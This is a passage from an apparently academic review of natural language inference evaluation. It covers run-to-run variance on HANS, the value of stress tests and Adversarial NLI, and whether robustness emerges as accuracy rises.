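For the pairs with subject and object swapped, the mean accuracy was 19%, so *σ*² is about 0.19 × 0.81 = 0.154 if all examples are equally hard. With no correlation between examples, the standard deviation between runs on 1,000 examples would be 1.2 points. McCoy and colleagues measured 17 points, which corresponds to *ρ* ≈ 0.19. At that correlation, one run on 1,000 examples is about as informative about the training method as one run on five unrelated examples, so generating more pairs from the same template would hardly improve the estimate.

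Averaging over more training runs makes the score more reliable. With a standard deviation of 17 points, the 95% margin of error for the average of *k* runs is about 33/√*k* points, or 33 points for one run, 19 for three and 11 for ten. These figures apply to one of the least stable parts of HANS, and other tests may need fewer runs. Zhou and colleagues still consider such datasets useful if researchers report results from several runs, and they recommend making the examples more diverse.

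The first results on HANS show the risk of relying on one copy of a model. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* reported that BERT got 0% of the swapped pairs right and discussed why it had failed to use the information it had about subjects and objects. That figure was accurate for the copy tested, but 100 copies averaged 19%, and at least one reached 66%. The failure on passives is better established, since no copy scored above 4%.

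The 2018 table gives one score per model and test, so it is unclear which of its smaller gaps would remain after retraining.

### Whether the tests are worth keeping

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, discuss adversarial filtering, which keeps only the test examples that particular models get wrong. They agree that the usual benchmarks have serious faults but argue that researchers should correct those faults directly, in fixed benchmarks whose training and test data come from the same source. These benchmarks should cover all the relevant phenomena, have consistent labels, be large enough to separate good systems from slightly better ones, and discourage systems with harmful biases.

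Stress tests are not filtered this way, but they would not meet these standards either. The six tests leave out almost half of the errors that inspired them, annotators rejected up to 14% of the labels they checked, and similar examples make the tests less informative than their size suggests. These are not strong objections to using the tests alongside a benchmark, which is all Naik and colleagues proposed. They also expected researchers to add new tests as models changed.

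*Adversarial NLI* defends collecting examples against current models. It concedes that checking the examples adds to the cost, but argues that people write better ones when they have to fool a model. The examples were also hard for models that were not used to collect them. Of the models that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned, the best scored 66.0%, 53.5% and 49.6% on the three rounds. If the examples had only exploited quirks of BERT and RoBERTa, later models of other kinds should have done better.

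A different objection is that robustness tests will become unnecessary. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science. They asked each question in 24 ways, for instance by rephrasing it, changing the worked examples or adding a random string. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer all 24 times.

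Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On film reviews, where every model scored between 95 and 97%, the models were robust on 81 to 94% of the questions. If a model with 96% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all 24 versions right for only about 38% of the questions (0.96²⁴). Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that models become robust on a task as they master it, and that researchers could focus less on measuring robustness separately.

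Much of this correlation comes from comparing easy datasets with hard ones. It is weaker evidence about two models with similar scores on the same dataset, which is the comparison stress tests are for. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found a clear exception on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. The study also covers only light changes that preserve the meaning, and the researchers warn that their conclusion may not extend to adversarial attacks. It has no counterpart to the antonym and number tests, where changing a single word changes the right answer.

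Stress test results over time support part of the argument. As benchmark accuracy rose from 74% to about 91%, the accuracy lost to misspellings shrank from 23 points to one or two, without any special effort to fix it. The loss from negated clauses also shrank, from 35 points to 14, but RoBERTa, which scored 90% on the benchmark, still lost 31.

Gupta and colleagues propose deciding test by test whether further robustness research is worthwhile. They collected 101 combinations of training and test data from recent papers and found 14 in which at least one model scored over 90% on ordinary data and lost at most three points on data from another source. They advise against further robustness research on those 14. For NLI, they would keep Adversarial NLI, HANS and the harder stress tests, among others, because accurate models still fail them. They also criticize some robustness tests. One automatic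 attack appeared to succeed against 94.9% of the MultiNLI pairs that a GPT-2 model had labeled correctly, but its success rate fell to 6% when they counted only altered pairs that kept their original label and got past a program trained to detect such attacks.

Evidence also comes from outside NLI. On a dataset of duplicate questions, all 19 models scored about 89% or more, but on a set of 53 simple tests of skills needed for the task, the lowest-scoring model got 51%. Larger models generally did better, though some scored 10 points lower on individual tests than a smaller version of the same model.

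Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, on WANLI, a newer dataset that they consider better than SNLI and MultiNLI. The model scored only 78.3% on WANLI's test data. It scored 97.8% on the subsequence pairs in HANS, compared with 70.3% for the best model trained on the older datasets, but 43.2% on one of the 2018 stress tests.
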